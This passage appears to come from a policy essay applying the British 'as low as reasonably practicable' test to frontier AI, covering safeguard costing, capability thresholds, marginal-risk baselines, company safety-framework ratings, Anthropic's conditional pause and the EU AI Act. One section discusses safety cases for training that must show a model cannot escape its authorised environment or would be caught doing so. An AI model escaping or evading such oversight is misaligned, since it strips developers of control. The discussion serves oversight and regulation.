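| It uses ALARP to remove a safeguard | The calculation begins with the money the operator would save |
| It writes the report to satisfy the regulator | The directors and the people running the plant don't use it |
| It relies on studies that disagree | Nobody can say which study the decision rests on |

Missing options are the hardest failure to detect from the operator's calculations, because the operator has made no calculation for them. Sometimes a team thinks of a measure and drops it for a bad reason. Rushton and Finch warn against dismissing a modest safeguard because adopting it would seem to admit that the plant should have had a better one. An AI developer might similarly be reluctant to monitor its users closely if doing so suggested that training the model to refuse harmful requests had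 not worked.

Splitting a worthwhile measure into parts can make it look useless. The £30,000 gas detection system for the chemical plant would prevent harm worth £12,600 at £2 million per death. Suppose it consists of £15,000 of detectors and £15,000 of automatic valves, and neither prevents an explosion without the other. An operator that assesses each part separately would find that it costs £15,000 and achieves nothing. Together the parts cost 2.4 times their benefit, so under a disproportion factor of three the operator would have to install them.

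Splitting can also happen more innocently, when a team works through its hazards one at a time. Rushton and Finch say this is normal, but that the team must still count all the benefits of each measure. Suppose a system for monitoring an AI model's users costs £30 million and prevents harm worth £2 million from each of three dangers: hacking, weapons and fraud. The system costs 15 times its benefit for each danger, but only five times its total benefit. If a measure can be rejected only when it costs more than ten times its benefit, the duty requires this system, but a developer that assessed each danger separately would reject it.

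Bundling works the other way. Suppose a valve costs £20,000 and prevents £10,000 of harm, while a blast wall costs £480,000 and prevents £15,000. Together they cost 20 times their benefit, so an operator held to a factor of ten could refuse both. On its own, the valve costs only twice its benefit, and the operator must buy it. A regulator could also bundle the wall with a £5,000 alarm that prevents £100,000 of harm. That package would cost about four times its benefit, so the operator would have to build a wall it could otherwise refuse.

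The remedy is to ask what each measure adds to the others. Ten measures have 1,023 possible combinations, so nobody will calculate them all, but an inspector can ask for calculations of the few that matter.

An operator deciding whether it may remove a safeguard should count only the costs still to come. Some operators may argue that the law cannot make them keep a safeguard it would not make them install today, but this counts installation costs they have already paid. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million to install and £10,000 a year to run, and prevents £4,000 of harm a year for 25 years. Before installation, it would cost £1.25 million for a benefit of £100,000, or 12.5 times as much, so the operator could refuse it if the threshold for gross disproportion were ten. After installation, only the £250,000 running cost remains, which is 2.5 times the benefit, so the operator must keep the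 safeguard.

This reasoning protects AI safeguards less well. A filter may be cheap to install, and most of its cost may be the business lost each day from customers it turns away. The developer would avoid that cost by switching the filter off, so a regulator would need another reason to object, such as the filter being recognised good practice. Removing a safeguard can also be right if the hazard has gone or something else controls it equally well.

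A report written only for the regulator may have little effect on the plant. Rushton and Finch describe one that went only to the company's health, safety and environment manager and the control room, and ask how the directors learned of it and accepted it. They think that once staff believe the leadership doesn't care whether the company has done enough, the staff stop asking, and the safeguards become less likely to stay in place.

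The last failure in the table is common in careful companies, because they carry out many studies. One operator had at least five kinds of risk assessment, made by different teams for different purposes, and their estimates for similar accidents were likely to conflict. The consultants want the operator to say which study it relied on, but they accept that the studies may disagree, since an early screening exercise may be pessimistic on purpose. An AI developer with its own tests, an outside evaluator's tests and reports from users should also be able to say which it relied on.

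### Capability thresholds and shifting baselines

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of estimating risk directly. Ziosi and colleagues explain that reaching a threshold triggers particular precautions. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's threshold for speeding up AI research if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Meta has used thresholds mainly to decide when to stop work, while Anthropic and OpenAI have used them to decide when to apply increasingly strict safeguards.

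How dangerous a model is depends on its abilities, but also on who can use it, what tools it can control and what attackers could already do without it. Ziosi and colleagues add that a particular precaution is hard to justify when a threshold isn't tied to a particular accident.

Even measuring a model's abilities can be difficult. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "more subjective" assessments than it would like. It had also reported in 2024 that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, though it thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated that ability. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these admissions, which a regulator could use to decide which tests to repeat.

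Developers increasingly judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds relative to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use inconsistent baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. The choice of baseline can decide whether a model appears to add risk. Suppose that 5% of attempts at some kind of attack would succeed with a new model's help. If 1% would succeed without any AI and 5% with a competitor's model, the new model adds four percentage points against the first baseline and nothing against the second.

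| Baseline | Attempts that succeed | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 4 percentage points |
| The developer's previous model | 3% | 2 percentage points |
| A rival's current model | 4% | 1 percentage point |

A developer could truthfully report any of the three figures in the last column, and would prefer the smallest. Some European transport rules also require only that a new system be no more dangerous than the state of the art. But a new signalling system usually replaces an old one, so passengers are no worse off if the two are equally safe. A new AI model is usually added to those already on the market, so it may give attackers another chance if one of the others refuses to help.

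Marginal risk is useful for judging a safeguard, because the British test also values a safeguard by how much it reduces risk. Blocking an answer that anyone can find in a library does little to reduce risk. But a small marginal risk doesn't mean that the total risk is below the upper limit.

### What the frameworks commit developers to

Stelling and colleagues, from the research organisation SaferAI, rated the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published after the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and gave more credit to firm promises than to phrases like "we may consider". The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company.

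The table shows results for five of the companies and the median for all twelve. "Risk tolerance" is the part of risk analysis in which a company states how much risk it will accept.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis | Risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
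| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | Below 10% |

No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, without giving the probability it would accept. xAI set a threshold for misuse of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain attacks, but set none for losing control of its models. No company described how it would choose a tolerance, and none set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

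These scores are limited evidence. Stelling and colleagues rated what companies wrote, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. They did not judge whether the promised processes were any good. Rankings also depend on the method. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but another rating, which looked beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework, which came third. The finding about risk tolerance is more secure than the rankings, because anyone can check that the documents contain no probability.

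A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This figure is the study's closest equivalent to relevant good practice, because a commitment that a rival has already made is some evidence that it is practicable. HSE would still want to know whether a practice worked before recognising it as good practice.

The ratings also showed that xAI may have removed a safeguard. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on tests of hacking ability. In August, xAI published the final framework without those thresholds. It may have had a good reason, but Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment when a company doesn't explain its changes.

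### Anthropic's conditional pause

The most disputed change of this kind came in February 2026, when Anthropic made pausing conditional on a significant lead over its competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused and the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

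GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, reports a second justification. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to announce it. This is a good criticism of letting a company assess its own models. Anthropic's remedy was to make the consequences of an honest announcement less burdensome, whereas the British remedy would be to have somebody else check the model.

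The change divided people who follow Anthropic. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, says the policy always allowed the company to revise key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter on LessWrong replied that the old text read as unconditional and that making it conditional was a massive change. The commenter has the better argument, because a power to rewrite a promise later is different from a condition written into it.

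Anthropic's reasoning could fit the British test, because a pause removes less risk if rivals would quickly fill the gap. The size of the company's lead is a reasonable sign of whether they would. But the developer would have to prove that rivals would fill the gap for the particular model and pause, and Anthropic can't see its rivals' unreleased models. A regulator with access to every developer could judge who was ahead.

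The new policy brings gains as well as a loss. Anthropic promises to report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether their benefits justify those risks, with outside review in some cases. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews and has had to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also clarified that month that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. This freedom allowed it to suspend some of its work in the summer without changing the policy, but it creates no obligation that a regulator could enforce.

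### Safety cases before training

The safety cases that Feakins and colleagues describe concern deployment. But the most serious incidents of 2026 happened while companies were training or testing their models, so a safety case made just before release would have come too late to prevent them.

A safety case for training would have to show that the model could not leave its authorised environment, or that the developer would detect an escape and stop it in time. In one respect this is easier than arguing that a released model is safe, because the developer controls the computers and knows who is using them. Outsiders can test the barriers by trying to break them. Keeping the evidence current is harder, because the model changes during training and results from the first week may no longer hold in the tenth. The developer would need to say in advance which new abilities would invalidate its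 argument and how often it would check for them.

Ziosi and colleagues raise doubts about safety cases in general. Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems, and they are less useful when the dangers are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, and a well-written one may create false confidence. The researchers also report that little is known about how developers decide to use new models inside their own companies, where the most advanced systems often run first.

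The law has also led companies to write separate compliance documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices align with Californian and European rules, but it still bases its decisions on its older Preparedness Framework, which goes beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a compliance framework alongside its main policy. This is acceptable if the legal document describes what the company does, but a regulator should ask which document the directors consulted when they approved a release.

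### "Reasonable" or "as far as possible" in European law

The European Union had to choose between something like the British test and a stricter one when it wrote its AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 required developers of "high-risk" systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible", and did not mention cost. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that this was unworkable and that the law should require what is reasonable.

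Their evidence comes from medical devices, where European law already used the phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated it as similar to ALARP, and the standard later instructed manufacturers to reduce risks without considering economics. Certification bodies complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk. One article advised companies to use a separate document if they wanted to consider the economic impact of risk. In practice, "state of the art" measures became evidence of compliance, but the authors find that term close to circular.

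Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a standard nobody can meet encourages companies to hide that they are weighing costs. A reasonableness test would make them openly weigh the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of precautions and the loss of usefulness they cause. For example, a surgical instrument that cuts with electricity is safer at low power but stops working below a certain level. The examples of evasion are few and partly second-hand, but they fit HSE's observation that countries with absolute duties tend to apply them flexibly.

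The authors take seriously the objection that a reasonableness standard lets a company's engineers make moral judgements on everyone's behalf when the company has an interest in the answer. They reply that regulators and the people affected must take part. Their case for the standard therefore depends on people outside the company being able to disagree with its judgements.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, is a compromise. Article 9(5) requires developers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development, wording that the European Parliament had proposed. The remaining risk must also be "judged to be acceptable", where Parliament had wanted "reasonably judged". However, Article 9(3) limits these duties to risks that the developer may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information.

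The word "feasible" is closer to Asquith's "physically possible" than to "reasonably practicable", so on a literal reading Europe chose the stricter standard for design. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann argues instead that developers must reduce risk until going further would be grossly disproportionate. That would bring the British test into European law. But the Act doesn't mention gross disproportion, and the source he cites is a paper on investment risk. The courts may eventually agree with him, but a developer would be unwise to count on it.

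Article 9 covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams, assessing credit and running power grids. It does not directly govern a general-purpose model that could help someone make a weapon. Developers of the most capable models have separate duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how they can show that they comply.

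A developer must justify the acceptance criteria it writes under the Code. For each systemic risk, it must define measurable tiers based at least on what the model can do, including a tier the model has not yet reached. Its safety margin must allow for faulty tests, faulty safeguards and later improvements in the model. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it. If the developer goes ahead, it must explain why in a report on the model.

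Like the British process, these criteria require a reasoned argument, but they contain no rule about cost and no common limit. As Ziosi and colleagues note, the Code also lets developers express a risk in words, such as "moderate". Two developers could use that word for probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred, and both would be following the Code.

### Who can contest the figures

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which is $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Legally, the Commission can do most of what a British safety regulator does. Having enough staff who can find the weaknesses in a developer's tests will matter more than the size of the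 fine.

American checks are weaker. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them for breaking their own commitments. According to Stelling and colleagues, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and it is unclear what counts as a violation. A fine of that size would hardly affect a developer's decision about whether to accept a restriction that costs £500 million. The rule also rewards vague writing, because a company that says it "may consider" a pause can continue without breaking its commitment.

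Outside auditors will start checking developers in Illinois in 2028. The White House accord also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The value of either kind of audit depends on what the auditor may question. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own procedure would approve a careful calculation based on an absurd probability. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to avoid asking hard questions.

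A process-based duty can do some good even if nobody contests the figures. An outsider with no view on the probability of catastrophe can check whether the developer listed its options, ran the tests it promised and told its directors the results. Such checks would reveal most of the failures in the chemical industry. Publishing the argument would also help, since rivals and researchers could point out measures the developer had left out.

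But those checks can't stop a developer from choosing a convenient probability. Suppose the company in the invented release case puts the yearly chance of an accident killing 10,000 people at 0.1%. It may then refuse the £500 million restriction, because the break-even probability is 0.5%. It has listed the restriction, costed it correctly and shown its directors the calculation. The decision depends on the 0.1%, and an inspector who checks only procedures has no grounds to object to that figure.

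A regulator doesn't know the true probability either, but it can ask what evidence would have led the company to say 1%, repeat the most important tests and compare the estimate with other developers' estimates for similar models. If the law follows Section 40, the regulator can also require the company to prove that the risk is below 0.5%, and treat an unexplained figure as a failure to do so. That would sometimes force a developer to restrict a safe model. Without such a regulator, the 0.1% would stand until an accident happened and a court asked where it came from.
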